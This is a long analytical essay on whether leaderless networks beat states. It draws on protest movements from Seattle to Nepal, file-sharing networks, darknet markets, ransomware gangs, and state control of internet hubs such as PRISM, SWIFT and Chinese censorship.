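In Seattle in 1999, small groups of protesters blocked the streets around a World Trade Organization meeting and forced it to cancel its opening ceremony. The talks collapsed a few days later. Arquilla and Ronfeldt counted this as a win for netwar, but the governments were already at odds over farm subsidies and labour standards. Two years later they met in Qatar, where few protesters could follow, and launched a new round of negotiations.

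The landmine campaign, which Arquilla and Ronfeldt called a "seminal case", achieved more. In December 1997, 122 governments signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China have never joined, and since 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have left, citing the threat from Russia. The campaign could persuade governments to sign, but it had no way to keep them in the treaty once they felt in danger.

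### How often mass campaigns win

Famous cases cannot show how often such movements succeed. The best-known source for that is a count by Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020) covers "maximalist" campaigns, which try to remove a country's leadership or win independence for a territory. A campaign counts as nonviolent if it relies overwhelmingly on unarmed methods such as protests, strikes and refusing to cooperate, although about 40 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns had a violent fringe. It counts as a success if it brings down the government or wins independence within a year of its peak, regardless of what the next government does.

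Analysts identified 628 such campaigns from 1900 to 2019, 325 nonviolent and 303 armed. Among the 565 that had ended, about 51 per cent of the nonviolent campaigns and 26 per cent of the armed ones succeeded outright. Nonviolent campaigns won more than 40 per cent of the time from the 1960s until about 2010, with a peak of 65 per cent in the 1990s. Since 2010, fewer than 34 per cent have succeeded, compared with 8 per cent of armed campaigns.

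People also started far more nonviolent campaigns over the same period. At least 96 began between 2010 and 2019, compared with 60 in the previous decade, which was itself a record. Mass unarmed campaigns have therefore become more common but less successful, and their success rate peaked before most of the world was online. This seems to weaken the claim that networks win more often. But Chenoweth classifies campaigns by whether they used arms, not by whether they had leaders, so the data are evidence about leaderless movements only if recent campaigns are more often leaderless than older ones. Chenoweth thinks many recent campaigns are leaderless.

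Cheap communication is only one of several reasons for the growth in numbers. Chenoweth also points to the end of the Cold War, when the superpowers stopped arming rebels, and to the erosion of democratic rights and rising unemployment among educated young people, which gave more people reason to protest.

The most recent figures cover a longer period, 1990 to 2020, and so average good years with bad ones. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) found that 91 of 199 nonviolent campaigns in that period succeeded, or 46 per cent. The success rate was 56 per cent for campaigns in which young people made up more than half of the front line. According to the website of Chenoweth's research group, the Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. That is a narrower group than all maximalist campaigns, but the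 figure is still hard to reconcile with a success rate of about a third.

Crabtree and Holbein (2026) dispute Chenoweth's comparison with armed struggle. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, they reanalysed the 2011 book in which Chenoweth and Maria Stephan made that comparison. They found misreported results, and estimates that shifted with modest changes to the statistical model. They concluded that the data give no clear basis for thinking nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. This criticism does not directly affect the finding of a fall since 2010, which comes from comparing nonviolent campaigns with one another, but it is a reason to treat small differences in these percentages with caution.

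### Why the success rate fell

Some explanations concern the movements' opponents. The surviving autocracies may be the toughest, having already beaten several challenges. Governments have also studied past uprisings, and now infiltrate movements and provoke them into violence before the movements have broad support. Peace Science Digest, summarising Chenoweth's earlier data, reported that 92 per cent of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 had met some lethal violence, compared with 80 per cent between 1900 and 2006, although mass killings of unarmed protesters had become rarer. Some scholars add that autocrats have less to fear from shooting protesters because the United States has lost interest in promoting democracy.

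Chenoweth accepts that governments may be getting better at this but doubts that it explains most of the fall. Omar al-Bashir's government in Sudan looked secure until a mass movement brought it down in 2019, and observers tend to recognise a regime's weakness only after it has fallen. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements, whose average peak participation fell from 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s to 1.3 per cent after 2010. Campaigns also rely too much on street marches, which are easy to call at short notice, and too little on strikes, which cost a government and its backers money. More than half of campaigns had a violent fringe in the 2010s, up from about a third, and such campaigns tend to do worse.

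In *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, Maksimovic and Raqib (2026) blame regimes for modernising their repression and movements for coming to mistake visibility for leverage. They also argue that judging a movement by whether a single round of protest topples a leader hides real gains. The effects of repression are hard to separate from those of a movement's own mistakes. If police agents start fights at marches, for example, the campaign is recorded as having a violent fringe, and the state's skill looks like the movement's lack of discipline.

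Easier organising could also lower the success rate by bringing out weak campaigns that people would once have abandoned, even if social media helped every movement. New campaigns have surged and their average size has dropped, which fits this explanation, so the falling rate alone does not prove that digital organising does harm.

### Crowds without organisations

Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist who spent time among protesters in Cairo and Istanbul, argued in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that organising through social media can weaken protest movements. She compared recent protests with the 1963 March on Washington, which brought about 250,000 people to the capital to demand jobs and civil rights. Its organisers spent months arranging transport, food, toilets and a sound system. The work was tedious, but it taught them to settle disagreements and trust each other, which could help them in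 the next campaign. Tufekci argued that a movement that gathers the same crowd in a week through social media skips this stage.

A government can also learn less from a crowd than it once could. In 1963 anyone who could bring a quarter of a million people to Washington had an organisation that might next run a boycott or turn out voters. A crowd that gathers on its own after a viral post shows that people are angry, but they may have no way to act together a month later, so a government that understands this can wait for them to go home.

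A leaderless movement has nobody who can decide to change tactics. Tufekci called the result a "tactical freeze", in which a movement keeps repeating the tactic that first brought it together. In 2013 protesters occupied Gezi Park in Istanbul to stop the government from building on it. The government offered to let the courts and a referendum decide, but it had chosen most of the people it talked to, and they could not commit the thousands of others in the park. The occupiers discussed the offer in scattered forums and mostly stayed, and police cleared the park on 15 June.

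Tufekci did not think technology had caused all of this. Many activists distrusted leaders long before Facebook existed, and they welcomed tools that let them manage without any. She also acknowledged that the tools were useful, as when four young people used Twitter and an online spreadsheet to keep ten field hospitals supplied during clashes in Cairo in 2011. Her argument implies that leaderless movements will be good at gathering people but poor at whatever has to follow, which can be checked against four later or larger uprisings.

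### Egypt and Hong Kong

In Egypt in 2011, the call to protest came largely from small youth groups and a Facebook page with an anonymous administrator. Crowds occupied Tahrir Square in central Cairo from late January. The government cut off the internet, but this did not stop them. Police and their allies killed more than 800 people across the country, but the army did not clear the square. Workers went on strike in the last days before President Hosni Mubarak resigned on 11 February, after eighteen days of protest, and the generals then took over.

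By Chenoweth's definition the uprising of 2011 was a success, but the protesters who had agreed on removing Mubarak had no way of agreeing on who should replace him. In the presidential election of 2012, two candidates who had courted supporters of the revolution won about 38 per cent of the first-round vote between them. Neither would stand aside, and both lost. Mohamed Morsi went through with 25 per cent, backed by the Muslim Brotherhood, a disciplined organisation more than eighty years old, and narrowly beat Mubarak's last prime minister in the second round. In 2013, after huge demonstrations against Morsi, the army removed him, and that August security forces killed more than 800 of his supporters in a single day. The general behind the takeover, Abdel Fattah al-Sisi, became president the next year.

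Hong Kong's protesters deliberately avoided having leaders in 2019 because the courts had jailed several prominent figures from the 2014 protests. They opposed a proposed law that would have allowed extradition to mainland China, and they organised through an online forum and messaging groups. Users voted proposals up or down, and sometimes took a poll on whether to hold a position or leave it. When the police became good at clearing streets, the protesters moved to the airport, shopping centres and the underground, under the slogan "be water". In November 2019, democrats won control of 17 of the 18 district councils.

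Hong Kong's leaderless protesters bargained badly in 2019. They had five demands, including an inquiry into the police and full democratic elections. In September the government agreed to withdraw the extradition bill, which met one demand, and protesters answered with "five demands, not one less". Nobody had the authority to accept the concession and negotiate for one or two more. Even a skilled negotiator, though, probably could not have persuaded Beijing to allow free elections. By June 2020 police had arrested thousands of protesters. That month Beijing imposed a national security law, and the authorities went on to arrest most of the leading opposition politicians.

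A small part of the movement did build an organisation. Hospital workers founded a union in late 2019, and in February 2020 they went on strike to demand that the government close the border with the mainland to keep out the coronavirus. The government shut all but three of its border checkpoints. Chenoweth uses the strike to show how much power essential workers have when they stop work together. The union later disbanded under the security law.

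### Bangladesh and Nepal

The uprising in Bangladesh began in mid-2024 as a protest against a quota that reserved 30 per cent of sought-after government jobs for descendants of those who fought for independence in 1971. The students' platform had dozens of coordinators across the universities and no single head. In late July detectives held six of the coordinators, who then appeared in a video calling off the protests. Coordinators who were still free rejected the statement and carried on. This fits Arquilla and Ronfeldt's argument about the advantages of networks, since no arrested leader could surrender on everyone's behalf.

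Security forces killed up to 1,400 people, and the killings turned a dispute about jobs into a demand that the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, resign. On 5 August the army declined to fire on crowds marching into Dhaka, and she fled to India after fifteen years in power. Unlike the Egyptians, the students had recognised spokesmen, who refused to accept a military government and proposed Muhammad Yunus, a Nobel laureate, to lead an interim one. He took office on 8 August, with student leaders among his advisers.

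They then had to win votes. Khilji (2026), in *Gen Z Protests Across Asia Offer a Delicate but Renewed Democratic Order*, reports the results of the February 2026 election, from which the authorities had banned Hasina's party. The Bangladesh Nationalist Party, which had governed before, fielded 290 candidates and won 209 seats. The students' National Citizens Party won six of the 30 seats it contested. Several of its leaders had resigned over its alliance with a conservative religious party. The new prime minister, Tarique Rahman, is the son of a former president and a former prime minister. He gave government posts to two younger politicians with roots in student protest, and there was also a referendum on constitutional reform. Still, most of the power that the students had taken from Hasina went to an older, hierarchical party with branches all over the country.

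Nepal's movement was quicker and more loosely organised. On 4 September 2025 the government suspended 26 social media platforms, while posts about the luxuries of politicians' children were circulating widely. A youth charity helped call a protest for 8 September and ran a server for it on Discord, a chat application popular with gamers. Police shot and killed 19 people that day. The next day, crowds burned down parliament and much of the government's headquarters, and the prime minister, KP Sharma Oli, resigned. The organisers had called for a peaceful march and could not stop the arson. This fits Chenoweth and Cebul's warning that movements without a central authority struggle to contain violence before it escalates.

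The protesters then used Discord to debate who should lead an interim government, and in a poll they chose Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She took office on 12 September. This counts against Tufekci's argument, because a crowd that had existed for less than a week settled on a negotiator and a candidate. But only a fraction of Nepal's young people took part in the poll, and Karki became prime minister because the president and the army chief agreed to it. The movement could quickly choose a person, but it could not govern the country for years from a chat room.

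The Rastriya Swatantra Party, founded in 2022, did that work instead. In the election of 5 March 2026 it won nearly two-thirds of the seats under Balendra Shah, a rapper who had been mayor of Kathmandu. Shah took Oli's own seat with almost four times Oli's votes. Nepal did better than Bangladesh in that voters threw out the parties that had ruled for decades, but the winner was again a party with candidates and a leader.

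A year after the uprising, injured protesters and bereaved families complained that the government had not delivered the medical care and jobs it had promised, according to the Kathmandu Post's *Gen Z uprising reshaped Nepal's politics* (2026). The newspaper's editorial, *A year on after Nepal's Gen Z protests* (2026), accuses the new leaders of bypassing due process. IANS's *Gen-Z revolution changes Nepal's politics, but economy struggles to keep pace* (2026), which puts the death toll at 77, reports that the economy has changed little. Chenoweth and Cebul had expected disappointments of this kind, because replacing a head of government is far easier than creating jobs.

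### Why some governments fell

The four uprisings differed less in how they organised than in how the security forces responded. The armies of Egypt and Bangladesh refused to clear the capital by shooting protesters, and Nepal's army chief helped to arrange a successor to Oli. In Hong Kong the police stayed loyal and had the backing of an outside power. *Why do some Gen Z protests succeed and others fail* (2025), published by the London School of Economics, similarly concludes from a wider set of cases that protests succeed against divided or vulnerable governments and fail where the security forces stay united, as in Iran and Morocco. This explanation risks circularity, because the clearest sign that a government was divided is that it fell. In Cairo and Dhaka, at least, the army's choice was visible before the outcome.

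Cheap communication probably contributed to these victories mainly by helping to gather very large crowds quickly, since soldiers may be more reluctant to fire on them. But it did not bring victory in most places. Waging Nonviolence's *How Gen Z movements around the globe shared tactics and challenges* (2025) lists leaderless uprisings in 11 countries in 2025. Heads of government or state lost office in three of them, Nepal, Madagascar and Peru. Several of the other movements wanted only a change of policy, and in Indonesia the president cut politicians' allowances after six days of protest. In Tanzania the crackdown left more than a thousand people dead.

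### Did the state lose control?

State control broke down for a few days in Bangladesh and Nepal. Police in Dhaka abandoned their stations after Hasina fled, and students directed traffic. In Nepal, more than 13,000 prisoners escaped from jails. But the army stayed intact in both countries, and within days each had a government that the ministries obeyed. A lasting breakdown would have been good evidence that leaderless movements erode state control.

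The governments in place after the protests also had power to use. *A generational change in Nepali politics* (Rana 2026) records that Shah took office on 27 March and that the next day his government took Oli, a former prime minister, and Oli's former home minister into custody. Weak coalitions had ruled Nepal for years, but the uprising led to a government with a large majority. Egypt's army was the country's strongest institution under Mubarak and was even stronger two years after he fell. In Madagascar, soldiers took power for themselves at the end of the protests. Hong Kong's government lost control of its streets for months, but by the end of 2020 it had more legal power over its opponents than ever before.

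Protesters forced states to abandon particular decisions, such as Nepal's ban on social media, and officials elsewhere may now hesitate before they try the same. This limits what governments can do, but it has not stopped them from extending their reach in general. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) puts the average country's digital repression score at 0.16 in 2025, up from 0.12 in 2021, and attributes the rise largely to AI.

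Of the movements described here, the Zapatistas took the most from a state and held it the longest. They have kept part of Chiapas under their own local governments for three decades, through six changes of president. They relied on a disciplined armed organisation that holds territory, as the branches of al-Qaeda do, and on a leaderless network of sympathisers that made it embarrassing for the Mexican state to crush them.

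## How did file-sharing networks and online black markets fare?

People who swap songs online never have to agree on a strategy, so they avoid the problem that undid the FLQ's cells in Quebec and the crowd in Gezi Park. They barely count as a network by Ronfeldt and Arquilla's strict criteria, because most of them have no obligations to one another. File-sharing is still a good test of one part of netwar theory, the idea that a system with no headquarters is hard to shut down.

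### Napster's directory

Napster, a free program released in 1999, let people copy music files directly from each other's computers. The company never held the songs, but it kept a list of who had them. *A&M Records, Inc. v. Napster, Inc.* (2001), a ruling against the company by the Ninth Circuit, a US appeals court, describes how this worked. When a woman in Ohio logged in, say, the program sent the names of her song files to Napster's servers, which added them to a directory of the files available at that moment. When a student in Texas searched for one of those songs, the servers gave his program the internet address of her computer, and his computer copied the file from hers.

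The record industry had told Napster about more than 12,000 infringing files. The judges found that Napster would probably lose at trial because it knew of specific illegal copies, could have blocked the people offering them and had failed to remove them. Napster went offline in July 2001, and its users could no longer find one another.

Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, has no central directory. A user's program sends each search to a few other computers, which pass it on to others until one has the file or the request expires. According to the Congressional Research Service's *File-Sharing Software and Copyright Infringement* (2005), a search could reach more than 8,000 computers. When film and record companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, two firms that distributed decentralised programs, a district court observed that if both firms shut down, their users could go on sharing "with little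 or no interruption".

The firms behind the file-sharing programs still lost in court. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting copyright infringement is liable for the infringement that follows. Grokster closed that year, and in 2010 a judge ordered the company behind LimeWire, the most popular Gnutella program, to disable it. No court could disable Gnutella itself, because it is a published set of rules that any programmer can use. But most people relied on companies for easy-to-install programs, and courts could order those companies to stop.

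### The price of having no directory

Every Gnutella search went to thousands of computers that did not have the file. *Mapping the Gnutella Network* estimated that 50,000 connected computers generated about 330 terabytes of traffic a month, excluding file downloads. That is 6.6 gigabytes per computer, at a time when many people still used dial-up modems.

In *Search in Power-Law Networks* (2001), Adamic, Lukose and colleagues proposed sending each search to the best-connected computers first. In their simulation of a network of 10,000 computers, a search covered about half the network within a dozen steps, but finding a particular computer still took 217 steps on average. The method also makes the network depend on these hubs, which an opponent would most want to find.

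BitTorrent, released in 2001, is better at moving large files. It cuts a file into pieces, and everyone downloading the file passes on the pieces they already have. A server called a tracker helps downloaders find each other, though later versions of BitTorrent can work without one. Websites such as The Pirate Bay list the available files.

These lists did not guarantee that a file matched its description. Cuevas, Kaune and colleagues (2010), in *Is Content Publishing in BitTorrent Altruistic or Profit-Driven*, traced who had first posted more than 55,000 files on the two biggest listing sites. In their main sample, around 100 publishers supplied two-thirds of the files and three-quarters of the downloads. Some of these publishers were advertising their own profitable websites. Others were antipiracy agencies or criminals spreading malicious software, and their fakes made up 30 per cent of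 the files. The sites deleted fakes and closed the accounts that posted them, but millions of people still started downloading the fakes.

The listing sites were also easier to sue than the many downloaders. Mininova removed most of its listings in 2009 after losing a case in the Netherlands. A Swedish court convicted four men behind The Pirate Bay the same year, but the site stayed online.

### What streaming did to music piracy

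Napster's closure did little to stem the copying, according to *Contributory and Vicarious Liability for Peer-to-Peer File Sharing Services*, a chapter in an open law textbook. Record companies' revenue kept falling after the courts ruled against Napster, Grokster and LimeWire. Revenue reached its low of $13.1 billion in 2014, according to Music Business Worldwide's *As recorded music revenues hit $31.7B globally* (2026).

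Revenue then rose for eleven years in a row as people took up licensed streaming services such as Spotify. IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026), from the record industry's trade body, reports revenue of $31.7 billion in 2025, with 837 million people using paid accounts. Streaming brought in nearly 70 per cent of the total. The recovery looks less complete after inflation, since the industry's 1999 revenue of about $22 billion would be worth more than $40 billion today.

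Visits to music piracy sites fell by 40 per cent in 2025, to 8.4 billion, according to MUSO's *2025 Piracy Trends and Insights* (2026). MUSO sells antipiracy services, and it warns that one visit can mean one song or thousands, so the volume of copying may have fallen less. Most of the leading music piracy sites now extract audio from licensed platforms, so they depend on the firms they take from. Television piracy drew ten times as many visits as music piracy, and MUSO says this is because viewers would need several subscriptions to see everything legally.

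The technology for sharing songs without a company still works, but most listeners no longer use it. Streaming firms offer a central catalogue that is quick to search and has no fakes planted by antipiracy agencies. That convenience seems to have drawn listeners away from file sharing, which a decade of lawsuits failed to do.

### How a darknet market works

Illegal drugs have no licensed competitor of this kind. A darknet market is a website where independent sellers offer drugs and other illegal goods, usually by post. It uses Tor, software that relays traffic through a series of volunteers' computers so that visitors and police cannot easily locate the website's server. Buyers pay in a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin, which they can send without a bank.

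Buyers and sellers on an online black market cannot sue each other, so they rely on the market for trust. The market holds the buyer's money in escrow until the buyer confirms that the parcel has arrived, and the buyer then leaves a review. *Signalling strategies and opportunistic behaviour*, a study of AlphaBay, the largest market of its day, used data collected over three days in January 2017 on 6,033 sellers and 1.27 million reviews. AlphaBay also let sellers ask for the money before delivery, which made fraud easier.

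Sellers on online black markets are scattered, but a few administrators run each market's server, hold the deposits and settle disputes. That makes each market a small hierarchy and a hub that everyone else depends on. The administrators can steal everything they hold, which users call an exit scam. *Counterfeits on Darknet Markets* (2022) reports what happened to nine markets, most of them active in 2014 and 2015. Police closed two, the owners of two others shut them voluntarily, and the other five ended in exit scams.

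OpenBazaar, launched in 2016, tried to do without administrators by letting buyers and sellers deal directly from their own computers. James Arps and Nicolas Christin tracked it for fourteen months and reported in *Open Market or Ghost Town?* (2020) that only about 80 people were active on an average day. The company that developed it ran short of money and shut down its servers in 2021.

### From Silk Road to Operation TorNado

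Silk Road, which Ross Ulbricht opened in 2011, was the first large darknet market. The number of sellers nearly doubled in the six months to August 2012, according to *The challenge of decentralized marketplaces* (2017), though most newcomers soon left. The FBI arrested Ulbricht in October 2013 and seized the site. *Online Black-Markets* notes that six other markets were already running and that many Silk Road sellers already traded on them. Each seller could sign messages with a secret encryption key, so buyers could check that they were dealing with the same person as before, and a seller's reputation could outlast the market where he had earned it.

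In November 2014, police from 17 countries closed more than two dozen sites, including Silk Road's successor, in Operation Onymous. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni measured the effects in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (2017), using a program that repeatedly copied the markets' pages. They found that supply and sales fell, prices did not change, and trade recovered within about two months. Two of the largest markets, Agora and Evolution, stayed open after the operation, but Evolution's owners disappeared with their customers' money in March 2015.

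Police tried a cleverer approach in 2017 with Operation Bayonet. Dutch police secretly took control of a market called Hansa on 20 June and kept it running. In early July, American and Thai police took AlphaBay offline, and many of its users moved to Hansa, where the Dutch police were recording messages and postal addresses. The police closed Hansa on 20 July. *Lost in the Dream?* (2018), by Rolf van Wegberg and Thijmen Verburgh, followed sellers to the next big market and concluded that the Hansa takeover had done more harm than earlier closures. Sellers who came from Hansa were more likely to drop their old names and keys, and so lose the reputations attached to them.

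The broadest study, *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2019), used bitcoin records covering 31 markets and 24 unexpected closures. Total trade dipped only briefly after a closure, whether the cause was a raid or an exit scam. The most active users moved quickly to other markets, while less active ones tended to drop out. Of those who moved, 66 per cent went to the same surviving market, although nobody had the authority to direct them. They probably chose the market that already had the most trade, and their arrival made it the next large target.

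The closure of Hydra, a Russian-language market that had taken most of the world's darknet revenue, had a lasting effect. German police seized its servers in April 2022. Chainalysis, an American firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that darknet markets' total revenue fell from $3.1 billion in 2021 to $1.5 billion in 2022. By 2024 it had recovered to only about $2 billion. A closure evidently does more damage when the market is so large that no existing rival can absorb its users.

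In June 2025, European police closed Archetyp, which had more than 600,000 users. Abacus, a leading rival, disappeared the following month, probably in an exit scam. Police have also learned to use seized records to find the traders. Evidence from one captured market led to 150 arrests, according to Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors. An operation announced in May 2025 led to 270 more (The Record, *Global law enforcement arrest 270 tied to dark web drug sales*). The latest total is 354 arrests across 14 countries between May 2025 and October 2026 (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*).

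The US attorney general said that the TorNado operation had effectively paralysed sellers on darknet markets, according to InternetUA's *США та партнери провели найбільшу міжнародну операцію проти наркоторгівлі в даркнеті* (2026). This is hard to believe, since the 354 people arrested included buyers and AlphaBay alone once had 6,033 sellers. Counts of closed websites are a worse guide to the damage done to these markets. TechRadar's *Global Europol crackdown knocks over 373,000 dark web sites offline* (2026) describes an operation against a single operator, whose sites took money for child abuse images and hacking services and delivered nothing.

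### Following the money

Bitcoin gives its users less anonymity than many of them assumed, because anyone can read the ledger that records every payment. The ledger shows addresses, which are strings of characters, instead of names, but *A Fistful of Bitcoins* (Meiklejohn et al., 2013) showed how to link addresses to names. When one payment draws on several addresses, the same person almost certainly controls them all, so investigators can treat them as one group. Meiklejohn's team then made 344 transactions with exchanges, shops and other services to learn which groups belonged to them.

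Online black markets are vulnerable at the exchanges where people turn bitcoin into ordinary money. Most countries require exchanges to record their customers' identities, so an investigator who follows a payment from a drug market to an exchange can ask for a name. In the TorNado investigation, Chainalysis linked sales on several markets to the wallets of two brothers in Florida. Police suspect them of selling more than 95,000 fake oxycodone pills, which InternetUA links to at least three deaths.

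Some criminals have turned to Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides the sender, the recipient and the amount. The online black market Archetyp accepted only Monero, but police still found its operator. Monero hides the payment trail, but a market's operator still has to rent servers, sign in to them and spend the profits, which can leave other evidence.

### Ransomware

Ransomware is software that scrambles a victim's files so that criminals can sell the victim the key. Most gangs now also steal the data and threaten to publish it. Developers write the software and run the website where the gang negotiates ransoms and publishes stolen data, and brokers sell access to companies' computers. Other criminals, called affiliates, carry out the attacks and pay the developers a share of each ransom. This arrangement is a franchise, which Arquilla and Ronfeldt used as their example of a hub network.

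LockBit, the largest gang of 2022 and 2023, took 20 per cent of each ransom. In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners seized LockBit's website and servers, and posted notices for affiliates who logged in. They also announced that the gang had kept data from victims who had paid to have it deleted, which gave future victims a reason not to pay. In May they named the leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian. LockBit set up new sites within a week of the seizure, but its active affiliates fell from 194 to 69. Chainalysis estimated that its income dropped by about 79 per cent in the second half of 2024.

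A rival gang, ALPHV, ended much as Evolution had. In March 2024 an affiliate complained that ALPHV's operators had kept his share of a $22 million ransom, apparently paid by a US health company, and the operators shut the gang down. Affiliates moved to other gangs, as drug sellers had moved to other markets. *Ransomware attacks hit SMBs harder than ever* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Qilin and a gang called The Gentlemen were competing for first place.

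The table gives yearly totals for the trade as a whole, with Chainalysis's first estimate for each year beside a later one. Chainalysis publishes an estimate early each year and usually raises it later, as it identifies more of the gangs' addresses.

| Year | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $350 million | $905 million |
| 2021 | $602 million | $983 million |
| 2022 | $457 million | $567 million |
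| 2023 | $1.1 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 2024 | $814 million | $892 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | – |

The revised figures still show the fall in ransomware payments in 2024 that *Ransomware Payments Dropped Dramatically Last Year* (Scott, 2025) reported. The apparent fall of 8 per cent in 2025 may disappear once the 2025 estimate is also revised, because it compares a first estimate with a revised one. Even so, payments remain well above the $220 million that Chainalysis counted for 2019.

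The number of attacks has not fallen either. Gangs claimed 4,641 victims in the first half of 2026, up from 4,381 a year earlier, according to Bitdefender, a security firm cited in Inside IT's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). Gangs have reason to inflate these claims. *Ransomware Surges in July After Q2 Lull* (Coker, 2026) reports a further rise of 19 per cent between June and July.

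Victims now pay less often. Coveware, a firm that negotiates with the gangs for victims, reported that 85 per cent of its clients paid in early 2019 and 23 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Better backups and doubt about whether criminals keep their promises explain some of this decline. The gangs have responded by looking for victims who fear publicity. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) warns that several groups are now telephoning senior partners at American law firms to trick them into handing over files.

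### Where the states' reach ended

Police and courts could close almost any single directory, market or gang website once they had found it, if the country hosting it cooperated. Whether they could also arrest the people behind it often depended on where those people lived. Khoroshev remains in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens, and an American reward of up to $10 million has not brought him to trial. Rostislav Panev, whom American prosecutors accuse of writing code for LockBit, was living in Israel. Israeli police arrested him in 2024, and he was in an American jail by March 2025.

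Police seizures did not remove the demand for drugs or the affiliates' skill at breaking into companies, so the next market or gang usually had customers or affiliates within weeks. But each replacement was also a hub, with administrators and other people's money. Operation Bayonet and the operation against LockBit, which made users distrust the hub as well as closing it, seem to have done more damage than Operation Onymous, which only closed sites.

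## How did states extend control over the internet?

An American court could force Napster offline, and the FBI could seize Silk Road, because each service depended on servers the authorities could reach. The internet as a whole has no such server. Any network can join by agreeing to pass data along, and if one route fails, the data can take another. The idea came partly from Paul Baran at RAND, who wanted a communications system that could survive a nuclear attack, thirty years before Arquilla and Ronfeldt first wrote about netwar. But most traffic passes through a few places, where states have learned to watch or block it.

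### Why a decentralised network has hubs

The internet runs on physical equipment, most of it owned by companies. Several hundred undersea cables carry almost all data between continents and come ashore at a limited number of landing stations. Networks swap traffic at exchange points, which are buildings where their cables meet, and internet providers connect homes and phones to the rest of the internet. Commercial services run on top of this equipment, including platforms such as Facebook, the app stores where most people get their phone software, and the card companies that handle payments.

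Cost explains much of the concentration. Connecting fifty networks directly to one another would take 1,225 lines, the same number that made an all-channel group of fifty so expensive, while connecting them through one exchange takes fifty. Platforms grow for a different reason. People join the messaging service their friends already use, which makes it more attractive to the next newcomer. The darknet traders who moved to the same surviving market after a police raid probably made a similar choice.

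Pressure on any of these layers can affect people who never deal with the state applying it. In 2018 a German court let the country's foreign intelligence service go on copying traffic at the Frankfurt exchange, one of the world's largest, over the operator's objections. In October 2019 Apple removed an app that Hong Kong protesters used to track the police, soon after a Chinese state newspaper criticised the company for offering it. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, without a court order, after it began publishing secret American diplomatic cables. WikiLeaks later said it had lost 95 per cent of its revenue.

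### Weaponised interdependence

The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued in *Weaponized interdependence* that lopsided networks of this kind give lasting power to states with authority over the hubs. Such a state can watch what passes through a hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell. It can also deny an opponent the use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Besides legal authority over the hub, the state needs laws and agencies that allow it to do these things.

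PRISM, a US National Security Agency programme that the contractor Edward Snowden revealed in 2013, shows how the panopticon effect works. Suppose an analyst wanted to read the Gmail messages of a man in Karachi. Even if he and the people he wrote to had never been to the United States, Google stored their messages and had to obey American law. Once a year, a secret court approved the government's general rules for choosing foreign targets. The analyst then selected the man's address, and Google had to hand over his messages without a judge reviewing his case. A 2011 court opinion put the total for this kind of surveillance at more than 250 million internet communications a year. About nine-tenths came from internet companies, and the rest from cables inside the United States.

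The best-known case of the chokepoint effect is Iran's loss of access to SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that most of the world's banks use to send each other payment instructions. Early in 2012 American senators proposed sanctions on SWIFT if it went on serving blacklisted Iranian banks. The European Union, which has direct authority over SWIFT because it is based in Belgium, ordered the cut-off in March, and SWIFT disconnected about 30 banks within days. Foreign refiners lost the ordinary way of paying for Iranian oil. Iran's oil exports fell by roughly two-fifths in 2012, partly because of a European embargo on the oil itself. SWIFT reconnected most of the banks in 2016, after a nuclear agreement. When the United States left the agreement in 2018, SWIFT suspended some of the banks again, even though European governments opposed the new American sanctions.

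American officials have since used export rules in a similar way, and one such order in June 2026 led a developer to withdraw its two most advanced AI models worldwide, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

Iran's exclusion from SWIFT does not directly test whether hubs help governments against networks, because Iran is a state. But non-state groups use the same hubs. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT's records to trace terrorists' payments. A hub is useful for this only while people keep using it, and Farrell and Newman warned about governments overusing hubs. Russia and China have built their own payment-messaging systems, and Snowden's disclosures gave technology companies a commercial reason to encrypt their customers' messages.

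### What Chinese censors remove

China's government controlled the internet without depending on hubs abroad. It blocked Facebook, Twitter and most of Google's services, and Chinese companies built replacements that must censor their users to stay in business. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts worked out what these companies were removing. During 2011 their computers copied posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese sites soon after the posts appeared, and later checked which had disappeared. About 13 per cent had, most of them within a day.

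Posts that attacked the Chinese government or its leaders survived about as often as posts that praised them. Censors instead targeted posts about events that could bring people together offline, and removed supportive and hostile ones alike. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour spread in one Chinese province that iodised salt protected people from radiation, and shoppers rushed to buy it. Censors deleted posts about the salt, although neither the rumour nor the buying was political.

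The method missed posts that were blocked before publication, and many Chinese sites hold posts for review. For *Reverse-Engineering Censorship in China* (2014), the same three researchers ran an experiment. They opened accounts on 100 sites and wrote and submitted posts, choosing at random whether each one dealt with a protest or similar event and whether it took the government's side. Posts about collective action were much more likely to be censored, whichever side they took, while criticism by itself made no detectable difference. The researchers also set up a social media site in China, bought the censorship software that other sites used, and asked the supplier's support staff how to run it.

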